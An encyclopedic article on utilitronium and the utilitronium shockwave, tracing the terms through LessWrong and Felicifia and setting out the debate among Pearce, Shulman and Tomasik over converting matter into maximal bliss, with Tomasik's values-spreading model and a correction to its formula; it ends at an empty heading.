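# Utilitronium and the Utilitronium Shockwave in Utilitarian Debate

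## What utilitronium means and where the word came from

Utilitronium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most utility per unit of matter and energy. Utility here usually means pleasure, so writers tend to picture a substance, or a vast bank of computers, that does nothing except feel good. A utilitronium shockwave would convert all reachable matter into utilitronium, spreading outward at close to the speed of light. The British philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, traces the name to the image of self-replicating probes carrying the conversion from galaxy to galaxy.

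Nobody knows how to make utilitronium, and so far people have used the idea in moral argument. A theory that requires people to produce as much happiness as they can seems to imply that they should convert matter into utilitronium once the technology exists. Utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether this is a reason to want the conversion or to doubt the theory.

### The ethical views involved

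Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on wellbeing, but they differ over what wellbeing is and how to add it up. Hedonistic utilitarians look at pleasure and pain, while preference utilitarians look at whether people get what they want. Some utilitarians care about the average level of wellbeing, others about the total.

Total hedonistic utilitarianism, often called classical utilitarianism, is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of pleasure minus pain. Magnus Vinding, who once held the view, describes it in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022) as the claim that people should maximize "the net amount of happiness minus suffering in the world". If P is all the pleasure anyone ever feels and S is all the suffering, each weighted by intensity and duration, then the value of a whole history of the universe is P − S. This value does not depend on who the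 subjects are or what they are made of. Creating a new happy being raises the total, as does making an existing one happier, and a unit of pleasure in engineered matter counts as much as a unit of pleasure in a person.

Negative utilitarians hold that only the reduction of suffering matters in itself, or that it always takes precedence. On the first view, P drops out of the formula. On the second, P can break ties but can never compensate for additional S.

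Many people's views fall somewhere in between. One way to represent these views is to weight suffering and write the value as P − wS. If w is 1, the result is the classical view. If w is 100, it takes a hundred units of pleasure to offset one unit of suffering. Brian Tomasik, an essayist prominent in this debate, distinguishes positive-leaning utilitarians, who give relatively more weight to creating pleasure, from negative-leaning utilitarians, who give more to preventing suffering. The term "suffering-focused ethics" covers every view that prioritizes preventing suffering, including views that are not utilitarian. There is no agreed unit for comparing a minute of delight with a minute of agony, so two people can both set w at 1 and still disagree about how much bliss would make up for a day of torture.

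In April 2011, the pseudonymous poster Hedonic Treader asked on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, whether it would be good if life from Earth never spread through the galaxy (*Are increases in existential risks good or bad?*, 2011). The poster had seen an estimate that such a spread could add about 10⁴¹ years of life. Hedonic Treader thought that for a negative utilitarian, anything that makes the spread less likely is generally good, because it lowers the expected number of beings who could suffer. For a classical utilitarian, the answer depends on what those lives would be like.

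Ryan Carey, who called himself an "ordinary utilitarian" and treated positive and negative utility as symmetrical, wanted to reduce the risk of extinction because he thought humans would more likely than not become more ethical. Jesper Östman had already argued that even a negative utilitarian might favor colonizing other planets to relieve suffering there, if the amount of suffering is astronomical and the colonizers themselves would suffer little. These conclusions depend heavily on guesses about aliens and descendants, as well as on moral theory.

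### From computronium to utilitronium

"Utilitronium" was modeled on "computronium", which Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in 1991 as a form of programmable matter, a material that could simulate virtually any real object. "Computronium" then came to mean whatever arrangement of a given amount of matter makes the best possible computer. By 2001 it was in a glossary from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group with close ties to the later discussion site LessWrong. Science fiction writers also used the word.

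Utilitronium borrows the extravagant meaning of computronium. A LessWrong user called PeerInfinity created the entry for it on the site's wiki and explained it as similar to computronium, but designed to maximize utility instead of computing power. Like computronium, it is more or less uniform, since a designer who has found the best small lump has no reason to make any other kind. Both also have a single quantity to maximize, so any matter used for something else is wasted.

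Computing power has a physical definition, so engineers can count the operations a device performs per second and per kilogram, and if two of them disagree, one has made a mistake. Utility is different because two people could have a complete physical description of the same lump of matter and still disagree about its worth if they hold different theories of value. They could disagree even if both accepted hedonism, which is a claim about what is good and does not include a rule for working out which physical systems feel pleasure, or how much. A designer of utilitronium would need that rule before starting.

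"Utility" is also ambiguous. Economists and AI researchers use it for a number that ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy an agent's goals, whatever those are. Utilitarians in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, tie it to happiness. PeerInfinity covered both meanings. For a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, utilitronium is paperclips. For a classical utilitarian, one of its most likely forms is computronium running simulations of minds that feel the highest pleasure a mind can feel.

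In the first sense, calling paperclips utilitronium means only that one peculiar agent would turn the available matter into them, whether or not paperclips are good. The classical utilitarian's version includes a moral claim and the factual claim that a simulated mind really feels something. Pearce's description of utilitronium as matter and energy "optimised for raw bliss" avoids the factual claim because it doesn't mention computers.

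A later revision of the wiki entry added that no homogeneous organization of matter will be optimal for more complex values. Someone who values variety, for instance, cannot get it from endless copies of the same arrangement. Utilitronium in the strict, uniform sense can therefore be optimal only for agents and theories with fairly simple goals, and total hedonistic utilitarianism is the best-known moral theory of this kind.

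### Orgasmium, hedonium and dolorium

LessWrong had a second word, "orgasmium", for a uniform substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss. The wiki's editors presented it partly as a warning that an AI instructed to maximize happiness might tile the universe with orgasmium. People who find that outcome repellent cite it as evidence that human values do not all reduce to happiness.

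The wiki's orgasmium page once redirected to the utilitronium entry. On the discussion page for PeerInfinity's orgasmium entry, an unsigned commenter objected to the redirect, arguing that utilitronium is matter optimized for the utility of its creator and need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium is matter that itself experiences the utility. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, replied on 19 January 2011 that the redirect had been a minimum-effort improvement on what came before, and that the page was now better. He added that the commenter must have meant bliss or happiness, since utility "isn't necessarily 'experienced'". For example, a heap of paperclips has maximum utility for the paperclip maximizer, but the paperclips feel nothing.

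"Hedonium" has since largely replaced "orgasmium". The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits the word to Carl Shulman, a researcher who also took part in Felicifia, and to an essay of 24 March 2012 in which he asked whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.) The entry also credits Shulman with defining "dolorium", the arrangement of resources that produces the most pain.

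Successive versions of the LessWrong entry are consistent with that account but don't prove it. An early version uses only "orgasmium", a later one adds "also known as hedonium", and the latest uses "hedonium" as the main name and gives "orgasmium" as the alternative. LessWrong's editors call hedonium the hedonistic utilitarian's version of utilitronium. On the EA Forum, "hedonium" and "utilitronium" are sometimes synonyms, but editors there note that "utilitronium" can also refer more broadly to whichever state a theory treats as the ultimate bearer of value. For a preference utilitarian, that would be satisfied preferences.

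### Felicifia and Brian Tomasik

Much of the early discussion among utilitarians took place on Felicifia, a forum named after Bentham's "felicific calculus", his scheme for adding up pleasures and pains. Louis Francini (2020) writes in *Complete archive of the Felicifia forum* that Seth Baum first used the name for a personal blog in September 2006, turned it into a community site that December, and that the forum moved to new software, phpBB, in 2008. Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper set up the phpBB version, according to the EA Forum's history. The older site stayed open, used mostly by spammers, until 2010, according to a summary of Tomasik (2018), *History of Old Felicifia*.

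The newer forum stayed active until the mid-2010s. Its members discussed several ideas that effective altruists later adopted, including earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate the income) and concern for wild animals. According to the EA Forum's editors, Toby Ord and Shulman contributed, and Sam Bankman-Fried, later notorious as the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, visited regularly. After years of glitches the forum became inaccessible, and Francini built a browsable archive of it.

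Tomasik joined the new forum in October 2008 and posted more than a thousand times. He was then writing as Alan Dawrst, and he used that name in an interview with The Hoover Hog, an online publication. He explained that he had little interest in virtue or rules of conduct. He saw the world as a pond full of drowning children, and he wanted to know how to get them out.

He differed from others in where he looked for suffering. He put the probability that insects can suffer at about 0.2. With some 10¹⁸ insects alive, he pointed out, even a probability of one in a million would make the expected number of suffering insects a hundred times the human population. He applied the same calculation to animals that die young in the wild and to "laboratory universes" that physicists might one day create.

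In the 2011 thread on extinction, Tomasik (addressed there as Alan) declined to take a side on whether humanity's survival would be good. He preferred to support work that would lead any surviving descendants to reduce suffering, and he was donating to two animal advocacy groups, Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, for that reason. He later used the term "values spreading" for trying to shape the future by persuading more people to share one's moral values, and he discussed utilitronium under that heading.

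### Who used the words first

The earliest firm date for "utilitronium" is Nesov's reply of 19 January 2011. The word had already been coined by then, since the exchange was about an existing redirect. PeerInfinity wrote in an early version of the wiki entry that the concept was missing from Wikipedia and hard to find through Google, but that it came up in some LessWrong comments. PeerInfinity did not name the commenters, but LessWrong opened in 2009, so their comments probably date from the two years before Nesov's reply.

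The evidence from Felicifia is later. All thirteen posts in the April 2011 thread concern the long-run balance of pleasure and pain in the universe, and one poster, Hedonic Treader, cites "gradients of bliss", Pearce's term for minds that always feel well but whose wellbeing still rises and falls in response to information. The word "utilitronium" does not appear in the thread. This is weak evidence that it was not yet in common use there, three months after LessWrong had a page for it.

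The word does appear in *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, a thread that Tomasik started. The archived posts have lost their dates, but one participant registered on 31 May 2013, so the thread was still active then or later. Hedonic Treader advised against using the word except perhaps with rationalist audiences who already knew it, and Tomasik agreed that anyone promoting the idea should find a better name.

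In the same thread, Hedonic Treader quoted a complaint about aggregate utilitarianism from Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong split off from. The quoted passage does not contain the word "utilitronium", and the date of the word's first use on that blog is still unknown.

The origin of the full phrase "utilitronium shockwave" is harder to trace. A later revision of PeerInfinity's entry, also undated, added the definition of the shockwave. The blog Qualia Computing posted an excerpt containing Pearce's discussion on 20 March 2019, but the essay it comes from is earlier, and the date of his first use is unknown. He writes that utilitronium is "generally assumed to be" relatively homogeneous matter and energy, which suggests that the term was already in use. The revised wiki entry also has "relatively homogeneous matter", so one text may well have borrowed from the other, but it is unclear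 which.

This evidence doesn't establish who coined "utilitronium". Tomasik and the Felicifia regulars used the word, but nothing shows that any of them invented it. The surviving dates suggest that it first caught on at LessWrong, but this is provisional. Francini notes that only a minority of the posts from Baum's original community site are still viewable, so an earlier use could have been lost.

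## Whether total utilitarians should want the conversion

The case for the conversion rests on five premises. Together they imply that, in the best possible future, utilitronium has replaced nearly everything else.

| Premise | Objections that deny it |
|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. | Happy lives matter, and pleasure is only part of what makes them good. |
| Pleasures and pains add up across beings. | In an infinite universe the sums break down. |
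| It makes no difference where or when a feeling occurs, or who has it. | People care about remaining themselves, and existing people have claims that merely possible beings lack. |
| Some arrangement of matter yields far more pleasure than ordinary life. | Uniform bliss cannot sustain intelligence, and computers may feel nothing. |
| That arrangement can spread across the reachable universe. | The distances are too great, or faster competitors would get there first. |

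Suppose a kilogram of matter now yields *l* units of net pleasure a year and would yield *h* units as utilitronium. Converting *M* kilograms then adds (*h* − *l*) × *M* × *T* units to the total over *T* years. Almost all matter is gas, plasma or rock that presumably feels nothing, so *l* is zero nearly everywhere, and *M* is astronomically large.

This only ranks outcomes. To derive a duty from the ranking, a utilitarian also needs the rule that an act is right only if no available alternative would produce a larger total. Some people accept the ranking but reject the rule, because they think there are things nobody may do to others even for the best result.

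In *Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a technical problem for the adding premise. If the universe contains infinite amounts of pleasure and pain, a finite change makes no difference to the total. A shockwave with limited reach can add only a finite amount, so under the theory it would be no improvement. Bostrom concludes that something is wrong with any theory that has this result, since it would also make preventing a holocaust morally indifferent. A utilitarian who repairs the theory to give value to preventing a holocaust will probably find that it gives value to the shockwave too.

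As for the amount of pleasure, Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that conscious machines need not share the human limits on benefiting from extra resources. But Pearce argues in *David Pearce on Longtermism* that digital computers cannot bind scattered bits of experience into a single mind, and so are no more sentient than a toaster. If he is right, running software cannot produce utilitronium, though some other physical process might.

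### Pearce's account of the shockwave

Pearce was already treating the shockwave as an implication of classical utilitarianism in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013, collected in *Social Media Pre-2014* (Pearce 2013). He notes that the early utilitarians wrote for legislators, who could change laws but not the biology of pleasure. With mature biotechnology, a theory meant to guide penal reform might require people to rebuild the world as utilitronium.

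Pearce's self-replicating probes would convert the Galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the local supercluster. He thinks they would probably have to stop there. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so sufficiently distant galaxies recede too fast for even a probe near light speed to reach them. He adds that cosmology is in flux and the limit could change.

All this may be centuries or millennia away, but Pearce does not think a utilitarian can dismiss it for that reason. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 1 percent, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about one 21,000th of its full value. At the same rate, the 10⁴¹ years of life in the estimate that Hedonic Treader cited would be worth about two days today if they were 10,000 years away. Pearce rejects such discounting because a feeling is no less intense for occurring later.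 A utilitarian can still give less weight to a distant benefit because it may never arrive.

Pearce, himself a negative utilitarian, argues that once suffering is gone, classical utilitarians are the ones who endanger a happy civilization. They still have a duty to turn it into something happier, while negative utilitarians have no duties left and can leave it alone. People usually worry more about negative utilitarians, who might want to end all life in order to end suffering. Pearce repeated the argument in Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview marking thirty years since his book of that name.

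Pearce's comparison holds once suffering has been abolished. Until then, negative utilitarians have a motive for destruction that his argument does not remove, whereas the danger from total utilitarianism comes later.

Pearce does not recommend the shockwave. He wants to redesign minds so that they run on gradients of bliss, and he says that even strict classical utilitarians must work toward this for the foreseeable future. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce 2020), he also suggests that "cosmic engineering can wait" and that the best use of utilitronium may be to fuel the reward pathways of living beings.

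### Whether happiness could spread fast enough

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that stopping to make happiness would put probes at only a tiny disadvantage. His argument addresses an objection to the premise that utilitronium can spread. These probes would seem to lose to probes that only make more probes, which would take everything over billions of years.

He imagined two neighboring civilizations. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then start producing welfare. Until then, their probes only have to carry an instruction to produce it later.

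Any probe needs data for navigation and manufacturing, perhaps many exabytes of it (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that the extra instruction would add about one part in a billion to this data. Since data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, less than the random variation from meteorite impacts or the spacing of stars.

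In an endless universe, even that deficit would eventually defeat the slower probes, because the faster ones would surround them. Cosmic expansion prevents this by putting everything beyond the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race ends before the difference matters. The instruction also has to survive billions of years of copying. Shulman thought it would, because computers, unlike animals, can compare redundant copies and correct errors.

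The economist Robin Hanson, who had worried that competing colonizers would burn up most of the universe's resources in the race, agreed with much of this. He added that the strategy needs a lot of foresight and self-control, and Shulman answered that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human. Another commenter doubted that anyone would pay to launch happiness-making probes with no personal benefit.

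Shulman's figures are guesses, but even if they are wrong by a factor of a thousand, the lag would be only ten light-years in ten billion. His argument was about rich, happy lives, but it applies at least as well to utilitronium, which should take fewer instructions to describe. Pearce's doubts about interstellar travel do not affect the argument much, since they concern sentient biological travelers and the probes need not be sentient. Shulman did not show, however, that anyone would choose to send the instruction.

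### Losing oneself and losing intelligence

Pearce asks why gradients of bliss appeal to some people while utilitronium appeals to almost no one. He answers that people expect to survive the first but not the second. Someone who wakes up much happier still has their memories and most of their values, but if their atoms have become utilitronium, they do not seem to be there to enjoy it.

He then questions whether this should matter. People lose their sense of self during orgasm and rarely complain that it lasts too long. He asks whether anyone would want a far more intense pleasure to stop if it could continue forever. He also doubts that there is an enduring self to lose. A participant in a later EA Forum debate made a similar point by imagining someone being vaporized in their sleep and replaced a millisecond later by a perfect copy. If nothing bad has happened, the participant argued, identity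 over time cannot be what matters.

But the copy has all the sleeper's memories and plans, and utilitronium would have none, so a person can accept that the copying is harmless and still object to the conversion. The argument from ecstasy also relies on episodes that end, after which the same person returns and is glad of them. Such episodes are poor evidence that people would agree to one from which they would never return.

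There is some evidence that people can tire of even intense pleasure. One EA Forum commenter had learned to enter the jhanas, meditative states that can include strong physical pleasure. After about ten minutes the pleasure became boring, though no less intense, and the commenter felt tempted to do something less pleasant. This is one person's report, and utilitronium could presumably be designed without the capacity for boredom. But a hedonist who would overrule the meditator's wish to do something else needs to explain why the pleasure matters more.

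Pearce also makes the objection from intelligence. An intelligent mind must register whether things are going better or worse, and a mind that feels maximum bliss whatever happens gets no such signal. Pearce compares this constant bliss to direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centers, which he thinks is incompatible with critical insight. A mind that varies along gradients of bliss would still get the signal, even if its lowest moods were far above anything humans feel now, so it could look after itself and its surroundings indefinitely. Since a shockwave would eliminate any unneeded intelligence, Pearce suggests that a superintelligent utilitarian would be "ultimately self-subverting."

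A total utilitarian can accept nearly all of this. Utilitronium needs no intelligence if something else maintains it, and Shulman's probes separate the control system from the welfare it eventually produces. If one part in a million of the matter has to stay intelligent and only moderately happy to maintain the rest, total welfare falls by about one part in a million. Pearce's objection has more force for someone who values intelligence for its own sake, but that person already rejects the premise that only pleasure and pain matter.

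### Pleasure without happy lives

Utilitarians often describe the ideal future as one with a vast number of happy lives. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an EA Forum post, argues that hedonists are not justified in picturing the future this way. At present, only creatures with lives feel pleasure, so more pleasure means better lives or more of them. Advanced technology would make it possible to create pleasure without creating lives. The most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to simulate the moment when a marriage proposal is accepted and run it in a loop, without simulating the relationship that led up to it.

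Social contact could also require a lot of computation. The post compares simulated people to players in the online game World of Warcraft. A hundred players far apart each need only a connection to the server, but a hundred in one place also have to keep track of one another, which makes 4,950 pairs. A designer who wants the most pleasure per unit of computation might therefore prefer isolated minds with no friends. The most efficient choice might be to simulate a butterfly's pleasure as it sips nectar from a marigold, repeated an astronomical number of times.

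One hedonistic utilitarian replied that the best mental states are probably rich ones. If the pleasure a mind can feel grows faster than the computing resources it uses, the best plan is to build large, interconnected minds rather than billions of butterflies. That premise is a guess, and nobody has data on how pleasure scales with computation.

The post has an answer that does not depend on the guess. Someone who thinks GDP is what fundamentally matters, but would stop pursuing it if it no longer tracked welfare, really cares about welfare. Similarly, anyone who would reject the butterflies if they turned out to be the most efficient option does not believe that pleasure is all that matters. This seems right, but it does not apply to a utilitarian who would accept the butterflies.

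Commenting on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell distinguished two utilitarian views. On one, happiness is what fundamentally matters; on the other, individuals matter, and happiness matters because it makes their lives go better. Chappell prefers the second, which gives no obvious reason to make pleasure that benefits nobody. He also expected that real hedonists in effective altruism would be too unsure of their theory to replace happy lives with hedonium.

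### Killing and replacing existing people

The objections so far concern what utilitronium would be like. Another is that a shockwave that reached Earth would kill everyone there. Knutsson (2017), in a paper later published in *Inquiry*, raises this objection against traditional utilitarianism. In one of his cases, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings whose total wellbeing will be greater, perhaps only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right.

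Ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, asked utilitarians on the EA Forum whether they accepted the implication. Shulman, who said he was not a utilitarian, rejected it and added that it was "practically self-defeating." Everyone else will oppose a group known to be willing to kill them for a higher total, but can trade with one that credibly promises not to harm them. Utilitarians therefore have reason to commit in advance to not harming others, by changing their ideology if they can, and otherwise by giving up unaccountable power and submitting to outside checks.

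Knutsson replied by asking whether it would be optimal for a dictator to hold back if that person already controls Earth, has made no promises and can ignore everyone who disagrees. Shulman suggested some reasons to hold back. The dictator might be in a simulation built to test such behavior, might one day meet aliens, or might take the decision as evidence of what dictators on other planets will do. He conceded that without any such considerations the dictator would commit the atrocity, and said this gives everyone else reason to keep such a person from power.

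Knutsson found these considerations speculative and thought a new scientific discovery could undermine them. He has the stronger argument about the theory, because it makes the victims' safety depend on facts about simulations and aliens rather than on any moral claim of their own. Shulman's point is still good advice for utilitarians now, since none of them controls Earth.

In the same thread, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on ethics, described a case without coercion, in which almost everyone is a utilitarian and someone invents a way to replace humans with happier beings. Utilitarianism would then endorse humans voluntarily replacing themselves. Another participant, Michael St. Jules, found this much less repugnant, since nobody would be imposing anything on anyone else. If many people share that reaction, much of the horror at replacement is about force rather than the end of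 humanity.

Some theories block the argument at an earlier step. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy existing preferences but neutral to create new ones and satisfy those. On this view, the bliss of future utilitronium cannot compensate anyone for being killed. Such views also imply that creating happy beings is never good in itself, which total utilitarians deny.

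### Sparing the inhabited regions

Pearce offers a compromise that he calls theoretically inelegant. The shockwave would convert everything outside the biosphere, or outside whatever region posthuman civilization occupies. Minds inside that region would experience gradients of bliss. He expects few objections, because most people wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon.

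In a galaxy of about 100 billion stars, sparing one star system gives up about one part in 100 billion of the possible bliss. Leaving its people alone also produces the larger expected total if it raises the project's chance of success by more than that proportion, which it would if there were almost any risk of them resisting.

A strict maximizer still counts the spared system as a vast loss, because only the size of the total matters, not the proportion lost. The Sun has roughly five billion billion times the mass of all living humans, and on this view every kilogram of it could be converted into blissful matter. Once the probes have taken everything else, nobody can resist them, so the practical reason for sparing the last system disappears. The compromise is safe only if the utilitarians have bound themselves to it beforehand, as Shulman recommends, or if they care about something besides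 the total. Shulman, citing Bostrom, thought that refusing to leave existing beings even one galaxy out of billions would be absurdly overconfident.

*Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* is a later and more enthusiastic version of the compromise. It appeared on the EA Forum in 2022 or later, since a reply quotes William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published that year. Its thesis is that even a slight increase in the chance of a shockwave outweighs almost any other good a person could do. Tomasik had applied the same style of reasoning to utilitronium in 2013. The probes would convert only unthinking matter outside inhabited solar systems. This limit is meant to calm people's fears and to hedge against the possibility that there is more to existence than pleasure.

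The plan is a very lopsided hedge, since it gives more than 99.999 percent of the universe to a single theory. One commenter wanted much of that matter for art, culture and diverse conscious beings, and was willing to trade but not to hand it over. Another thought the plan a bad idea for anyone not extraordinarily confident in hedonism, and preferred MacAskill's "long reflection," a secure period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. The commenter admitted that delay would lose some bliss, but thought this loss small compared with the harm of being wrong. A third pointed out that even a convinced supporter should work on human survival and spaceflight for now, since no one will be able to build hedonium for centuries at least.

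A short story on LessWrong, apparently from after February 2024, depicts a shockwave without the compromise. The narrator is a six-year-old who has heard that everyone will soon be happy forever. She expects unlimited candy and a mermaid toy that really works, and can't understand why the adults keep crying. They seem to expect the wave to destroy her.

Readers disagreed about whether the adults were right to grieve. One thought a universe of optimized experience was clearly better than one full of particular happy people, but said that converting anyone by force would violate their property rights, including those over their own bodies. This reader accepts the utilitarian ranking of outcomes but rejects the rule that people must always bring about the best one. An opponent replied that living things had evolved, without their consent, to cling to life even in misery, so leaving them alone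 does not respect a free choice. But if the wish to survive is discredited because nobody chose it, the liking for pleasure is too, since it also evolved without anyone's consent.

Several readers said they would welcome the wave, and some cited Buddhist ideas about letting go of the self. One of them had first assumed that the people in the story would live on in bliss. After learning that they might die instead, this reader called the ending bittersweet but still preferred it to the intense suffering on Earth. The same reader thought nobody should start a shockwave, because no one could be sure beforehand that the converted matter would feel bliss rather than agony or nothing.

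## Tomasik's 2013 argument for promoting utilitronium, and what he withdrew

In *Values Spreading is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*, Brian Tomasik argued that people who want to fill the universe with utilitronium, which nobody can make yet, should put recruiting other supporters ahead of preventing human extinction. Extinction would stop humans from launching probes, but he argued that survivors who don't want utilitronium won't make it. The essay is on his website, Reducing Suffering, and the EA Forum's *Moral advocacy* entry dates it to 6 April 2013.

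Tomasik argued that people who care a lot about increasing pleasure, as well as preventing suffering, should promote utilitronium, but he did not share their view. He is a negative-leaning utilitarian, and he had mixed feelings even about preventing extinction because he feared that space colonization would multiply suffering. In the Felicifia thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, he wrote that he was "not actually out to sell the idea" and cared more about preventing awful experiences.

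### The model

Tomasik imagines Bob, who wants as much of some good thing as possible. Bob expects future people to have enough computing power to produce vast amounts of it, so he concludes that he should help humanity survive. Tomasik compares this reasoning to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because someone has to want them. If Bob wants utilitronium, he has few allies, since most people think it would be boring and pointless.

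Let P be the probability that humans colonize space, N the number of people competing to shape the future, and U the number of them who want utilitronium. Bob values a universe full of utilitronium at 1 and an empty universe at 0. Tomasik at first also gives 0 to a colonized universe without utilitronium, because he expects utilitronium to produce pleasure orders of magnitude more efficiently than anything else people would build. He guesses that P is above 10 percent and maybe above 40 percent, and that U/N would be below 10 percent even among rational posthumans.

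If all N people have an equal chance of deciding the outcome, Bob's side wins with probability U/N. If they divide the universe equally instead, his side gets U/N of the resources. The expected value of the future to Bob is P · U/N either way, and he can try to raise either factor:

- Work against extinction that improves the odds by X percent adds X% · P · U/N.
- Persuasion that increases the number of supporters by Y percent adds Y% · P · U/N.

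The two expressions differ only in the percentage, so Bob should choose whichever work achieves the larger percentage. Tomasik thought that a multi-million-dollar organization would be lucky to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, while a similar organization promoting utilitronium could plausibly increase the number of its supporters by 1, 5 or 10 percent. At 5 percent, promoting utilitronium would be fifty times as valuable as reducing extinction risk.

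He expected such a gap because nearly everyone already has reasons to prevent extinction, while almost nobody promotes utilitronium. When a commenter on LessWrong asked who was working to prevent extinction and with what budget, Tomasik added an answer to the essay. He counted biosecurity, nuclear nonproliferation and general efforts to prevent war, and he predicted that governments would spend more after smaller disasters frightened them. Someone on LessWrong replied that it is too late to start on AI safety once an AI has escaped control. That reply matters to the model because a dollar can achieve more against a danger that governments ignore until it arrives.

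### Giving other futures some value

The model so far treats a galaxy of happy, ordinary civilizations as worthless. Tomasik relaxes this by giving a colonized universe without utilitronium a value of E, which he thinks is probably below 0.001. Survival now brings Bob 1 with probability U/N and E otherwise. When U/N is small, that averages out at about U/N + E, so work against extinction adds X% · P · (U/N + E). The value of persuasion barely changes. Dividing the value of extinction work by the value of persuasion gives

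(X/Y) · (1 + E/(U/N)).

Tomasik's example has 5,000 supporters among 500 million people, so U/N is 0.00001. If E is 0.0001, then E/(U/N) is 10 and the ratio is 11X/Y. Persuasion is better when Y is more than 11 times X. Tomasik thought Y would easily be that large, since with so few supporters X/Y might be 1/1000 or lower.

The advantage disappears as the movement grows. With 50 million supporters out of the same 500 million people, a well-funded organization might recruit another 50,000, an increase of only 0.1 percent. Tomasik thinks the extinction organization could do at least as well.

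Each lasting recruit adds about P/N to the expected value of the future, however many supporters there already are. But survival becomes more valuable to the movement as its share of the future grows. In the simplest version of the model, raising the probability of survival by 0.1 percent does as much good as five recruits when there are 5,000 supporters, and as much as 50,000 recruits when there are 50 million. The argument therefore applies to people with very unusual values, and it weakens as they gain supporters.

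### An error in the formula, and recruits who leave

Tomasik's expression for work to reduce extinction risk contains an error that he does not address. Assuming survivors colonize space, cutting the risk of extinction by X percent raises the chance of survival, P, by X% · (1 − P), not X% · P. Suppose P is 40 percent, so the risk is 60 percent. Cutting that risk by 0.1 percent lowers it to 59.94 percent and raises P to 40.06 percent, whereas Tomasik's expression gives 40.04 percent.

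Correcting the error multiplies the value of extinction work by (1 − P)/P. That factor is 1.5 if P is 40 percent and 9 if P is 10 percent, the low end of his guesses. If P is above 50 percent, the correction favors persuasion instead. The table shows how many lasting recruits would be as valuable as a 0.1 percent cut in extinction risk when 500 million people are competing to shape the future.

| Current supporters | E | Tomasik's formula | Corrected, P = 40% | Corrected, P = 10% |
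|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 45 |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 55 | 83 | 495 |
| 50 million | 0 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 450,000 |

The increase in supporters also has to last. Tomasik explains in a footnote that U/N is really the share of supporters in the far future, and that this share could fall back after a campaign. He thought a lasting increase of at least a few percent was plausible, but he had no data.

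Suppose a campaign adds 250 people, or 5 percent, to a group of 5,000 supporters. If E is 0, persuasion breaks even under Tomasik's formula when 2 percent of the recruits, or five people, stay permanently. Under the corrected formula, the share that must stay is 3 percent if P is 40 percent and 18 percent if P is 10 percent. If E is 0.0001, the required share rises to 22 percent under Tomasik's formula and 33 percent under the corrected one with P at 40 percent. With P at 10 percent, persuasion loses even if every recruit stays permanently.

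Tomasik's answers to two objections are in tension. Some people expect humanity to discover the right values as it becomes more intelligent, which would make persuasion unnecessary. Tomasik replies that the world forces organisms to get their facts right but nothing similar pushes them toward his values, and that moral tastes change much as fashions do. That is a good reason not to wait for everyone to agree, but it is also a reason to expect converts to abandon his values over time.

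He concedes that Darwinian competition or entropy will very likely erase anyone's values eventually. But he hopes that within a few centuries people will build a singleton, a single agency in control of the world, with a way to preserve its goals permanently. Separate regions of space that each preserve their own goals would also work. Persuasion would then need to last only until the goals become fixed, though that is still far longer than anyone has tracked its effects.

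### What to tell the public

On Felicifia, a poster called Arepo broadly agreed with Tomasik but thought "values spreading" was too narrow. Arepo wanted to compare anything that would improve life if humanity survives, including habits that spread by imitation, and suggested that the first person to hold a door open might have created more happiness than anyone in history. Tomasik replied that people already like having doors held open for them but don't generally think utilitronium is good. He couldn't think of an indirect method that would do more per dollar than direct advocacy.

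Hedonic Treader, who wanted to keep the word "utilitronium" away from most audiences, suggested avoiding "utilitarianism" too. People associate it with the repugnant conclusion, the implication that a large enough population of barely happy people is better than a smaller population of very happy ones. They proposed talking instead about simulated human minds doing things they love, such as having sex or being entertained. Cheap hardware the size of a USB stick might one day run such minds, and none of them would need to suffer.

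Hedonic Treader admitted that this was not utilitronium and that most people would reject it anyway. It also creates a problem for Tomasik's model, because people who come to want happy simulated humans do not yet support utilitronium. Unless they later do, they add nothing to U, and the future they want has the value E.

In the thread, Hedonic Treader described how an online encyclopedia's diagram of the repugnant conclusion had shown the huge population with less total happiness than the small one, when the thought experiment requires it to have more. After the editors corrected the diagram, Hedonic Treader found the huge population more attractive. If presentation can change intuitions this easily, values may be as malleable as Tomasik thought, but such changes may also be easy to reverse.

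### Christiano's reply

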